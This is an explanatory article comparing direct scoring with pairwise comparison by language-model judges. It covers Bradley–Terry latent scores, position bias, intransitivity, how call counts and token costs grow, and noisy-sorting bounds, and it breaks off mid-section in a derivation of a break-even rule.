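# Comparing or scoring many items with AI judges: how the cost of pairwise comparison grows and when fewer comparisons are enough

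## What is the difference between comparing items and scoring them?

A language model can act as a judge by taking a piece of work and a criterion and returning a verdict. Researchers use such judges to grade essays, rate other models' answers, and rank applications for grants or laboratory time. There are two basic ways to judge many items. In direct scoring, which many papers call pointwise scoring, the judge sees one item and returns a number. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two items and names the one with more of some quality. Each prompt and its answer make up one call, which takes time and costs money. Direct scoring takes one call per item, while comparing every pair takes a number of calls that grows roughly with the square of the number of items. Whether the extra calls are worthwhile depends first on what information each kind of answer contains.

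### Five proposals, judged both ways

Suppose a model judges five research proposals, A to E, on scientific merit. It first scores each one from 1 to 9, then compares each of the ten possible pairs once. In this invented example, the proposal earlier in the alphabet wins every comparison, except that E beats A.

| Proposal | Score (1–9) | Beats | Wins | Latent score fitted to the comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
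| A | 8 | B, C, D | 3 | 1.0 |
| B | 7 | C, D, E | 3 | 1.0 |
| C | 7 | D, E | 2 | 0.0 |
| D | 7 | E | 1 | −1.0 |
| E | 6 | A | 1 | −1.0 |

Scientists apply to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee for time on the instruments of a neutron source. Human experts score the proposals one by one. At most three experts read each proposal and each expert handles up to nine, so most pairs of proposals in the pool are compared only indirectly. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compare every pair of past proposals within each application round. Their prompt told the model to summarise both proposals, compare them and reason about which was better before answering A, B or a tie.

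A score on a nine-point scale carries at most about 3.2 bits of information, compared with one bit for a comparison without ties. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) questions whether this makes scoring better, because human scorers have calibration problems. Some mark too generously, others too harshly, and the same person's habits can change over time. A 7 is informative only if it means the same thing on every call, and a judge that sees one item at a time has little except the wording of the prompt to keep its scores consistent.

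Language models also tend to use only a few of the numbers on a scale. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked several models to rate political texts from 1 to 9 and found that the scores were "heaped" in this way. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave either a 1 or an 8 to most of the campaign advertisements it rated for negativity. The table shows a mild case of the same problem, where B, C and D all score 7 even though the comparisons put them in order.

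A comparison has no scale that could drift. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) argues that rankings built from comparisons should therefore stay stable through model upgrades and prompt changes, as long as the preferences are reasonably consistent. Whether comparisons are also more accurate has to be tested separately.

A judge's scores can contradict its own comparisons. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a conflict when the higher-scored item doesn't win the comparison, or when two items with equal scores don't tie. By that definition, four of the ten pairs above conflict. Three of them conflict only because the scale is coarse and B, C and D share a score. The fourth is a real reversal, in which E beat A even though A scored two points higher.

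### How comparisons become scores

The last column of the table holds latent scores. A latent score is an item's position on a scale that nobody observes directly, estimated from the judge's answers. The idea that such a scale can be estimated from better-or-worse verdicts goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting.

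Thurstone started from the fact that people are inconsistent. Someone who looks at the same specimen on several occasions perceives a slightly different degree of excellence each time, and these impressions scatter around a typical value in a normal distribution. In a comparison, the specimen that makes the stronger impression at that moment wins. Two specimens that lie close together will therefore swap places often, and two that lie far apart hardly ever. The proportion of wins becomes a measure of distance. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, all specimens have the same scatter and the impressions are independent, and the distance is

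S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂

where x₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the observed proportion of wins. The factor is the square root of 2, because the difference between two independent impressions scatters more widely than either alone. If the first specimen wins 73% of the time, x₁₂ is about 0.61 and the distance is about 0.87, in units of the scatter of one specimen.

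Most current work uses a close relative, the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already worked it out for chess tournaments in the late 1920s. It replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. If items i and j have latent scores sᵢ and sⱼ, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

With equal scores, each item has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored item a chance of 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The choice between the two curves matters little in practice, because the fitted models usually come out very similar, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*.

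In practice, the model's formula is used in reverse, to estimate scores from wins. The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the latent scores that make the observed answers most probable. With these scores, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. For example, the fitted scores in the table give proposal A a 50% chance of beating B, 73% against C, and 88% against each of D and E. Those chances add up to 2.99, which matches A's three wins to within rounding. Because the calculation uses only the total wins, A's single loss, to E, leaves it with the same score as B, even though A beat B.

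If A had also beaten E, A would have four wins and E none, and every answer would fit one perfect order. The model would then have no finite solution, because widening the gaps between scores would always make the answers slightly more probable. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth give the condition for a finite solution, which is that however one splits the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. A perfectly consistent judge therefore gives an order but no distances, because the distances come from the judge's inconsistency, as in Thurstone's theory.

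The model can also predict results for pairs that no judge has compared. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, analyzes a taste test of four versions of a food product in which tasters made 372 comparisons but never compared versions 3 and 4 with each other. The fitted strengths of versions 1 to 4, scaled to add up to 1, were 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. Under the model, an item's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two items' strengths, so version 3 should beat version 4 about 62% of the time. Bradley also tested the model against the five pairs that tasters had compared and found no reason to doubt the fit.

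Such predictions rest on the strong assumption that a single score can describe each item's quality. Five items form ten pairs, and each pair could have its own winning probability. The model replaces those ten probabilities with four numbers, because it gives each item a score but one score can be fixed arbitrarily to set the scale's starting point. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives rock–paper–scissors as a case where the assumption fails. Each option beats one of the others and loses to the other, and no set of scores can reproduce that pattern.

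### A scale without a zero

The formula uses only the difference sᵢ − sⱼ, so adding 5 to every latent score in the table, which gives 6, 6, 5, 4 and 4, leaves every winning probability unchanged. Comparisons can therefore determine how far apart the latent scores are, but not their overall level. Software sets that level by convention, for instance by making the scores add up to zero.

Comparisons therefore cannot show whether any item is good. A set of five brilliant proposals and a set of five hopeless ones could produce the same ten answers. This does no harm at Oak Ridge, because the facility has limited instrument time to hand out and, as Ding and colleagues stress, needs only the relative strength of the proposals. But comparisons alone are not enough for a foundation that funds nothing below a certain standard.

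Direct scores nominally have a fixed scale, but a 7 from a model may not mean what a 7 means to a human panel. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) found that models' scores for grant proposals agreed weakly with human scores in rank and did not agree in magnitude. The models did almost as well from the title and abstract as from the full text, which suggests they were making informed guesses more than evaluating the proposals. Anyone who wants to use a score as an absolute verdict first has to check it against items of known quality.

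### Position bias and transitivity

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the item shown first, or the one shown second, regardless of quality. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) models it as a bonus for the item in the favoured position. Suppose two proposals have a latent gap of 1 and being shown first adds 0.5. The better proposal then wins 82% of the time when it comes first (an effective gap of 1.5) and 62% when it comes second (a gap of 0.5). Someone who sees only the first order cannot tell this judge from an unbiased one facing a gap of 1.5. Judging the pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, but the average of the two effective gaps is then the true gap of 1, and half their difference is the bias.

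The size of the bias depends on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is within the range of chance. The effect on a single pair can be large. Licht and colleagues showed one pair of texts to a model four times, changing the order of the texts and the labels "1" and "2". The model's probability of choosing the same text was 99.6%, 30%, 80% and 65%, and they took the average, 69%, as its preference.

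Direct scoring also has an order effect, even though the judge sees only one item at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats a scoring rubric as a multiple-choice question and reports that, across six judges and four datasets, a score's position in the list of options influenced which score the model chose. The effect was large enough to change rankings and top picks.

Transitivity means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The comparisons of the five proposals violate it: A beats B, B beats E, and E beats A. E's win over A creates three such cycles, since C or D can take B's place. Statisticians measure this inconsistency with a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the number of cycles divided by the largest number possible. Five items allow at most five cycles, so that one result out of ten lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.4. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel,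 Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applies the coefficient to models that prioritise emergency patients and homeless households.

Real judges do produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Tossing a coin for every pair would turn a quarter of all triples into cycles, so even the worst of these judges is well short of random, though still often inconsistent. Direct scores can never form a cycle, because numbers can always be put in order. A scoring judge may be just as uncertain, but the uncertainty won't be visible in the scores. A lack of cycles also doesn't prove that a judge is right. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a method that shuffles the items at random and then answers every comparison according to the shuffled order. Its answers are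 perfectly transitive, but its next run produces a different ranking.

### What the user wants to know

How much this difference matters depends on whether the user wants only the best item, the top few in any order, a full ranking, or the distances between items. Someone who can fund only two proposals doesn't need the rest ranked. *Allocate Marginal Reviews* proposes assigning extra human reviewers to borderline conference papers, which requires only a coarse ordering that separates those papers from the clearly strong and clearly weak ones.

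Researchers usually measure success on the third goal, the full ranking, with the Spearman correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders through 0 for no relation to −1 for exact reversal. Ding and colleagues report correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the round, between Gemini's rankings of the Oak Ridge proposals and the human ones. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), which used direct scoring on 2,267 British applications, reports a mean correlation of 0.26 for its best model after averaging ten runs. The proposals, models and human reviewers all differed, so the gap between these results doesn't show which method is better.

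A single correlation also doesn't distinguish between the goals. Suppose the true order of the five proposals is A, B, C, D, E. A judge that swaps A and B has a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with the true order, and so does a judge that swaps B and C, or D and E. The first judge picks the wrong winner. The second picks the right winner but funds the wrong second proposal if there is money for two. The third judge's mistake doesn't change which proposals are funded if there is money for only one or two.

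Distances between items are the hardest to get right, and a good ranking does not guarantee them. When Licht and colleagues had models score the campaign advertisements without worked examples, Llama-3.3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B ranked them almost equally well, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.91 against latent scores fitted to human comparisons. Yet Llama's typical error in the scores was more than twice as large, 0.29 against 0.13. Distances fitted to comparisons also depend on how consistent the judge is. A gap of 1 means that one item wins 73% of the time, so the same two proposals will lie closer together if the judge is less consistent.

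## How fast do the comparisons, and the prompts they need, grow?

The five proposals in the earlier example form ten pairs. In general, each of N items can meet N − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, once from each side, so the number of pairs is

N(N − 1) / 2

For large N, the number of pairs is close to half the square of N, so doubling the number of items roughly quadruples it. When proposals arrive one at a time, scoring the 101st takes one call, but comparing it with every proposal already in the pool takes 100.

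| Items (N) | Scores, one per item | Fewest comparisons that connect all items, or find one winner (N − 1) | Fewest comparisons that can sort the items if every answer is right (log₂ N!, rounded up) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 22 | 45 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 525 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 | 8,530 | 499,500 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,999 | 118,459 | 49,995,000 |

### The fewest comparisons that can work

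A set of comparisons forms a comparison graph, a network whose points are the items and whose links are the compared pairs. If the graph has two separate pieces, the answers contain no information about how items in one piece compare with items in the other. Before the first comparison, five proposals are five separate pieces. Each comparison can join at most two pieces into one, so connecting all five proposals takes at least four comparisons, and connecting N items takes at least N − 1.

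Finding the best item also takes at least N − 1 comparisons. Every other item has to lose at least once, since an item that never lost might be the best, and each comparison produces only one loser. A knockout tournament uses exactly N − 1.

N − 1 comparisons, each answered once, can connect N items, but the Bradley–Terry model never has a finite solution with so few answers. Removing any one comparison splits the items into two groups, and since that was the only comparison between them, one group has no win over the other. A finite solution takes at least N answers, and if there are exactly N, they must form a ring in which each item beats the next and the last beats the first.

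Real data can fail this condition even with far more answers than that. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses people's answers to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The answers covered 60 kinds of pedestrian, which split into a group of 54 and a group of 6, with wins between the groups going in at most one direction. The researchers drew their test items from the larger group so that Bradley–Terry scores would exist.

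Sorting all the items takes more comparisons than connecting them. Five proposals can be ranked in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders, and the judge's answers must identify one of them. Six two-way answers have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, which is too few, and seven have 128, so no method can guarantee the order of five items with fewer than seven comparisons. N items have N! possible orders, so guaranteeing their order takes at least log₂(N!) comparisons. For large N, this is roughly N log₂ N − 1.44N.

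Simple methods come close to that minimum. Binary insertion keeps a sorted list and places each new item by comparing it with the middle item of the list, then with the middle item of the half where it belongs, and so on. Sorting 100 items this way takes at most 573 comparisons, against the minimum of 525. The method can skip most of the 4,950 pairs because it relies on transitivity, which means that a new item that loses to the middle item would also lose to every item ranked above the middle one.

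A single round of direct scoring uses even fewer calls, but scores on a nine-point scale can't fully rank 100 items. A full ranking requires about 525 bits of information, and 100 such scores carry at most 317. Even if the judge spread its scores as evenly as possible, 506 of the 4,950 pairs would be tied.

### From pairs to calls

Most studies ask about each pair more than once. They show it in both orders to cancel position bias, repeat the question because a language model's answer can change from one call to the next, and sometimes vary the wording of the prompt. These precautions multiply:

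calls = N(N − 1)/2 × 2 orders × repeats per order × wordings

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, used this design with 144 short descriptions of how an AI system might teach. For each of 48 educational principles, one description followed the principle, one was neutral and one contradicted it. In December 2025 Autenrieth asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 which description it would prefer in each of the 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 possible pairs. Asking about each pair ten times, five times in each order, took 102,960 calls, whereas scoring each description ten times would have taken 1,440.

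Many of those calls added little. GPT-5.1 gave the same answer all ten times for 7,606 of the pairs, or 74%. If Autenrieth had asked about each pair once in each order, and made all ten calls only where the two answers disagreed, the study would have needed at most 42,112 calls. But some pairs with a minority of contrary answers would then have looked unanimous. Another 1,018 pairs split five to five, which can happen when the judge is indifferent or when it always picks the option shown first.

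Chawla and colleagues also varied the wording. They gave seven open-weight models four sets of 50 items each: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Every pair appeared in four wordings and two orders, with M samples of each combination, or 8M calls per pair. Fifty items form 1,225 pairs, so even one sample per combination takes 9,800 calls for one model on one set, and 274,400 for the whole study. The variations let the researchers check whether wording or order was causing the models' cycles. These could not fully explain the cycles, because within every fixed combination the answers were still less consistent than sampling noise around a single ranking would allow.

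Scoring also needs repeated calls and several prompt wordings, because a model's scores vary between calls and between wordings. If both methods use the same number of repeats and wordings, those numbers don't affect the ratio of calls between them. For each repeat and wording, comparing all pairs of N items in both orders takes N(N − 1) calls, while scoring takes N. Pairwise comparison therefore takes N − 1 times as many calls as scoring, or 99 times as many for 100 items.

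### Tokens and money

AI developers charge for text by the token, which is often a short word or part of a longer one. They charge separately for the input a model reads and the output it writes. When a judge compares all pairs of N items, it reads each item N − 1 times instead of once. If 100 proposals have 500 tokens each, scoring them takes 50,000 tokens of proposal text. Comparing all pairs in one order takes 4,950 × 2 × 500 = 4.95 million tokens, and comparing them in both orders takes 9.9 million.

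Output grows more slowly than input, because the judge gives one answer per call regardless of how many items it reads. Comparing every pair once, in one order, takes N − 1 times as much input as scoring each item but only (N − 1)/2 times as much output, if the answers are equally long. The length of the answers therefore affects how much more the comparisons cost. Autenrieth's prompt allowed only "A" or "B", which kept the output very short. If a judge reasons before it answers, its output may be longer than its input.

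As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2, a model for demanding work, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At the other end of the range, Claude Haiku 5.5, for simple tasks in large numbers, costs $0.10 and $0.50. Suppose each proposal has 500 tokens and the judge writes 200 tokens per call. Ignoring the instructions in the prompt, scoring one proposal with Fable 5.2 costs 1.2 cents and comparing two costs 1.6 cents.

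| Items | Score each once, Fable 5.2 | All pairs in both orders, Fable 5.2 | All pairs in both orders, Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.20 | $158.40 | $1.98 |
| 1,000 | $12 | $15,984 | $199.80 |
| 10,000 | $120 | $1,599,840 | $19,998 |

Comparing every pair of 100 proposals costs $158 with Fable 5.2, which a laboratory about to hand out weeks of instrument time can afford. For 10,000 items, comparing every pair is prohibitively expensive with Fable 5.2 and still expensive with Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same $8 and $40 prices for GPT-6.2 Astra as for Fable 5.2, so the costs would be similar if the two models divide text into tokens in much the same way.

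If the judge compares every pair, the number of items a budget covers grows only with the square root of the budget, so a price cut adds proportionally fewer items than calls. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the price of the previous version, Fable 5.1, as $10 and $50. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less, so the same budget buys 25% more calls but covers only about 12% more items. Haiku 5.5 is 80 times cheaper than Fable 5.2, so the same budget covers about nine times as many items.

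A small trial can also give a misleading impression of the cost. In *Access Paths for Efficient Ordering with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate the price of a sorting job by running it on a sample and scaling up. In their example, scoring 20 items costs $0.02. A form of bubble sort, which has the model order four items at a time in overlapping groups, costs $0.05, or 2.5 times as much. A full job of 1,000 items has 50 times as many items, so scoring costs 50 times as much, or $1. The number of calls in bubble sort grows with the square of the number of items, so its cost rises 2,500-fold to $125, which is 125 times the cost of scoring.

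### Waiting time

The number of calls determines the bill, but the user's wait also depends on how many calls run at once. When the judge compares all pairs, no comparison depends on the result of another, so the user can send many at the same time. If each call takes five seconds, the 4,950 comparisons of 100 proposals would take almost seven hours one at a time, but just over four minutes in batches of 100, at the same cost. Developers limit how many requests a customer can make, however, and Anthropic sets its limits according to the customer's usage tier.

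Methods that save comparisons usually choose each comparison based on earlier results, so they have to wait for those results. Binary insertion, for example, can't start placing an item until it has placed the previous one. Its 573 comparisons, made one at a time, would take about 48 minutes. It makes roughly a ninth as many calls as the parallel run but takes more than eleven times as long. Other methods that save comparisons can run many of them at once. A knockout among 100 proposals needs 99 comparisons in seven rounds, and all the matches in a round can run in parallel, so it could finish in 35 seconds.

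OpenAI discounts eligible requests by 30% if it may take up to two hours to complete them, and by 40% if it may take up to eight. These discounts suit a full set of pairs, because the user can submit them all at once. Binary insertion has to wait for each answer before making the next comparison, so in the worst case, 573 answers at two hours each would take almost seven weeks.

### Does scoring always become cheaper?

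Brendan O'Connor's blog post *Pairwise comparisons for relevance evaluation* argues that scoring must be the better choice once a set is large enough. The post is about people whom researchers pay online to judge search results, but the argument applies equally to models. The work of scoring grows in proportion to the number of items, while the work of comparing them grows with its square. On a fixed budget, someone who scores can spend the difference on more judgements of each item and average out the noise. A comparison may well be easier to make than a score, and so cheaper, but only by a constant factor, which quadratic growth eventually overtakes.

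If the judge has to compare every pair, comparing soon becomes more expensive than scoring as the number of items grows, even when a single comparison is much cheaper than a score. Comparing all pairs of N items in one order takes (N − 1)/2 comparisons per item. If a comparison costs a tenth as much as a score, comparing all pairs costs the same as scoring each item once at 21 items, and more beyond that. If it costs a hundredth as much, the two costs are equal at 201 items. In the example with Fable 5.2, comparing 100 proposals in both orders costs $158.40, which would pay for scoring every proposal 132 times.

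Those 132 scores may not be useful, however. O'Connor was thinking of many different workers, whose individual errors partly cancel out. Scores from repeated calls to one model share that model's biases, such as the clustering on a few numbers that Licht and colleagues observed. Averaging the scores reduces the error that varies from call to call, but not these shared biases.

The argument's main weakness is its premise that the workload must be quadratic. O'Connor mentioned the exception in brackets, saying the quadratic workload is necessary "unless you do something horribly complicated with partial orders". In a partial order, some pairs have a known order and others don't. Every sorting method works with one, and this is now routine. LOTUS, a system that uses language models to process data, sorts with quicksort, which compares each item with a chosen reference item, splits the items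 into those above and below it, and repeats the process within each part. Zhao and colleagues put the number of calls this takes at the order of N log N.

Sorting also has a tipping point, because N log N grows faster than N, but the growth is so slow that the tipping point hardly matters. The minimum number of comparisons per item rises from 5.2 for 100 items to 11.8 for 10,000. If a comparison costs a tenth as much as a score, sorting with the minimum number of comparisons stays cheaper than scoring up to about 2,800 items, while comparing all pairs loses its advantage at 21. If a comparison costs a hundredth as much, the tipping point for sorting is a 31-digit number of items.

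There is no tipping point if each item takes part in a fixed number of comparisons. With 20 per item, 1,000 items need 10,000 comparisons instead of the 499,500 needed to compare every pair, and doubling the number of items only doubles the comparisons. Sampling a few pairs per item gives up some precision. But comparing every pair measures each item more precisely as the set grows, since an item takes part in 99 comparisons in a set of 100 and 999 in a set of 1,000. Part of the quadratic growth therefore comes from measuring each item more times, which the user may not need.

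O'Connor's remarks also suggest that most pairs are redundant. O'Connor points out that sufficiently consistent preferences can always be turned back into a numerical score for each item, and gives this as a reason to collect scores in the first place. If N scores can account for all N(N − 1)/2 answers, many of those answers must be predictable from the rest. Autenrieth's results fit this view. The 144 latent scores, one for each description, gave the right winner in 9,554 of the 10,296 pairs, or 93%. That figure somewhat overstates how predictable the answers are, because Autenrieth fitted the scores to those same pairs.

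In a harder test, Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the answers from the other pairs. A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted the hidden answers better than a single Bradley–Terry scale did. The mixture treats each answer as coming from one of several internally consistent rankings, as if different people were taking turns to reply. Skipped comparisons are harder to reconstruct for a judge like that, which is a reason to ask about more pairs. It is not a strong reason to ask about all of them, since the mixture also predicted the hidden answers from the pairs it had seen.

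### Wrong answers add repeats

The minimum for sorting assumes that every answer is right. If the judge makes errors, repeating each question and taking the majority answer can require more calls than asking once about every pair. Suppose a judge is wrong 10% of the time, independently on each call. Binary insertion on 100 items makes up to 573 comparisons. Asking 13 times about each gives about a 94% chance that every majority answer is correct, but takes up to 7,449 calls, compared with 4,950 for asking once about every pair.

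Better methods don't check every answer so thoroughly. An algorithm from 1994 by Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal already sorted with a number of noisy comparisons of the order of N log N, where the simple remedy of repeating every question needs the order of N log² N. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out exactly how many comparisons are necessary and sufficient for large N. If each answer is wrong with probability p, the number is

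N log₂ N × [ 1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)) ]

Here I(p) is the information in one noisy answer, which is a full bit when p is 0 and 0.53 bits when p is 10%. The first term in the brackets accounts for the comparisons needed to find the order from noisy answers. The second accounts for those needed to confirm it, since even checking a sorted list requires comparing neighbouring items until a mistake anywhere in the list is unlikely.

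At a 10% error rate, the two terms in the bracket add up to about 2.28, so 1,000 items would need roughly 23,000 comparisons, less than a twentieth of all pairs. The sum rises steeply as the judge gets worse, to about 10 at 30% errors and 43 at 40%. At 40%, 100 items would need about 28,500 comparisons, nearly six times the number of pairs, although the formula is only a rough guide for so few items.

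Two of the formula's assumptions are doubtful for language models. First, it applies the same error rate to every pair, but under the Bradley–Terry model the error rate depends on the gap between the items. A latent gap of 0.4 between two proposals already gives a 40% error rate, and neighbours in a long ranking are often closer than that. Second, the formula assumes that repeated answers about the same pair are independent. GPT-5.1 gave the same answer all ten times on 74% of Autenrieth's pairs, which suggests that a model's repeated answers are often far from independent. If such a judge is wrong about a pair once, it will probably be wrong every time it is asked.

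Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, studied the extreme case in which repeating a comparison gives no new information. Recovering the exact order of a large set is then impossible, even with an answer for every pair. But on the order of N log N comparisons are enough to find an order close to the true one. The average distance between an item's place and its true place stays bounded as the set grows, and the largest distance grows only with log N.

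## When does a comparison tell you more than a score?

Comparing many items usually takes more calls than scoring them, so it is worthwhile only if the comparisons provide more information about the latent scores. Comparisons worked out from scores can never give a better estimate than the best one based on the scores themselves. For example, if proposal A has a score of 8 and B has a 7, anyone can work out that A is better, but nobody can recover the two scores from knowing only that A is better. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that no calculation on a set of data can add information about the thing the data measure.

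The theorem is correct, but it covers only comparisons computed from scores. Shah and colleagues reply that a judge who sees two items side by side might compare them directly, without scoring each one and subtracting. The comparison is then a new measurement, and its errors may be smaller than those in the scores. For example, it is easier to see which of two circles is bigger than to say what percentage of a box each one fills.

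Thurstone's theory shows one way this can happen. The simple version described earlier treats the judge's impressions of the two items as independent. In Thurstone's general law, the impressions can be correlated, and the noise in a comparison has the variance

σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the scatter of the two impressions and r is the correlation between them within one judgement. A judge in a generous mood overrates both items, and the shared part of the error cancels when the judge compares them. If the judge scores the items on separate occasions, the moods may differ and nothing cancels. Researchers can try to remove such habits afterwards, for example by subtracting each scorer's average. But this often works badly, according to Wang and Shah, in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, because people's miscalibrations are far more complex than a constant bias.

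### Seven experiments with human judges

To test their reply, Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 workers, who were randomly assigned either to score items or to compare them. In one experiment, some workers estimated the distance between two cities for each of 16 pairs, while others saw two pairs at a time and chose the one whose cities were farther apart. The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

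For distances, the 2014 preprint reported that 17% of direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of those computed from scores, which is almost as bad as guessing. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, revised the 46% to 20% and changed several other figures. Taglines and search results have no right answer, so for those tasks the "errors" are the rate at which workers disagreed with each other.

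| Task | Errors in 2014 version, comparing / scoring | Errors in 2015 version, comparing / scoring | Median time per worker in 2015 version, comparing / scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
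| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

In the revised figures, comparing still has a lower error rate than scoring in six of the seven tasks, but the advantage is large only for circles and piano notes. Scoring now has the lower error rate for taglines, where the original gap was small.

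The times are also less favourable to comparing than they look. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) lists the number of answers in six of the experiments. These counts imply that workers who compared answered half as many questions as workers who scored, such as five pairs of photographs instead of ten single ones. A comparison of two ages therefore took about 6 seconds, and a single age estimate took about 7. For taglines, a comparison took 50 seconds and a score took 34. Comparing was slower per question in four of the six tasks, though faster per item viewed in all six.

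Rastogi and colleagues also tested whether the two formats produce different patterns of wins. They repeatedly shuffled the answers between the formats and counted how often chance produced a difference at least as large as the real one. For the six experiments combined, this happened in about 3 of every 1,000 shuffles, which is good evidence that people don't compare by scoring first. Individually, only the photograph experiment showed a clear difference, though each experiment had far fewer answers than the combined set. For distances, 75% of shuffles produced a difference at least as large as the real one. The test can show that the answers differ, but not which format is more accurate.

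A lower error rate on individual comparisons also doesn't guarantee better latent scores, because a direct score carries more detail than a comparison. Shah and colleagues tested this on three tasks by repeatedly drawing five workers from each format and fitting latent scores to their answers. For spelling, the average squared errors were almost equal, at 0.358 for comparing and 0.350 for scoring. For piano notes, they were 0.444 for comparing and 0.508 for scoring, with overlapping margins of error.

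The rankings favoured comparing more clearly. Shah and colleagues measured them with Kendall's tau, which is 1 minus twice the share of pairs in the wrong order. Comparing reached 0.28 for spelling and 0.51 for piano notes, while scoring reached 0.13 and 0.30. The gap for distances was larger, 0.55 against 0.09, but that result is doubtful. The figures are unchanged from the 2014 preprint, and a tau of 0.09 means that about 46% of pairs are in the wrong order, which matches the old error rate for scoring but is hard to reconcile with the revised 20%.

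### The theorem

Shah and colleagues also asked which format gives better latent scores in theory. Suppose a user asks n questions about d items. In scoring, each item receives n/d scores, and each score equals the item's latent score plus normally distributed noise with variance σ_c². In comparing, every pair comes up equally often, and the judge's answer depends on the difference between the latent scores plus noise with variance σ². The theorem concerns the expected squared error per item, using the best possible method of estimation on the least favourable set of latent scores. If n is large enough, the results are

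scoring: error = dσ_c²/n

comparing: 0.0008κ × dσ²/n ≤ error ≤ (5/κ²) × dσ²/n

Here κ is a number between 0 and 0.25 that shrinks as the latent scores spread out relative to the noise. When one item is much better than the other, it wins almost every comparison, so the results give little information about the size of the gap.

Both errors scale as d/n, where d is the number of items and n is the number of questions, so doubling both leaves the errors unchanged. The choice between the formats therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is and how far apart the items are, not on the number of items. The one exception is that comparing every pair requires a large n. How the error changes when the user compares only some of the pairs is a separate question.

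The theorem's limits are too far apart to show which format is better in actual cases. Even when κ has its largest value, 0.25, the upper limit for comparing is 400,000 times the lower one. Comparing is then certain to do better than scoring only if its noise variance is less than an eightieth of scoring's, and certain to do worse only if it is more than 5,000 times as large. In their simulations, Shah and colleagues found multipliers of d/n between 0 and 9, while the theorem allows about 10,000. They left the exact boundary between the formats to future work.

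### A break-even rule

A rough boundary follows from simpler results. It is a back-of-the-envelope derivation, not a published theorem.

Suppose first that the judge reports how much better one item is than another, and that each answer is the true difference plus noise with variance σ². Each comparison involves two items, so n comparisons spread evenly over d items give each item 2n/d measurements, twice as many as n scores would. If each item is compared with many others, the errors in the others' estimates largely average out, and the squared error per item is about dσ²/(2n).

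A judge that only names the better item gives less information than one that also says how much better it is. Kipnis and Duchi (2017), in *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements*, proved that estimating the mean of a normal distribution from one yes/no answer per sample takes at least π/2, or about 1.57, times as many samples as using the full values. They also showed that one method reaches this limit as the number of samples grows. A yes/no answer therefore keeps at most 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in the full value.

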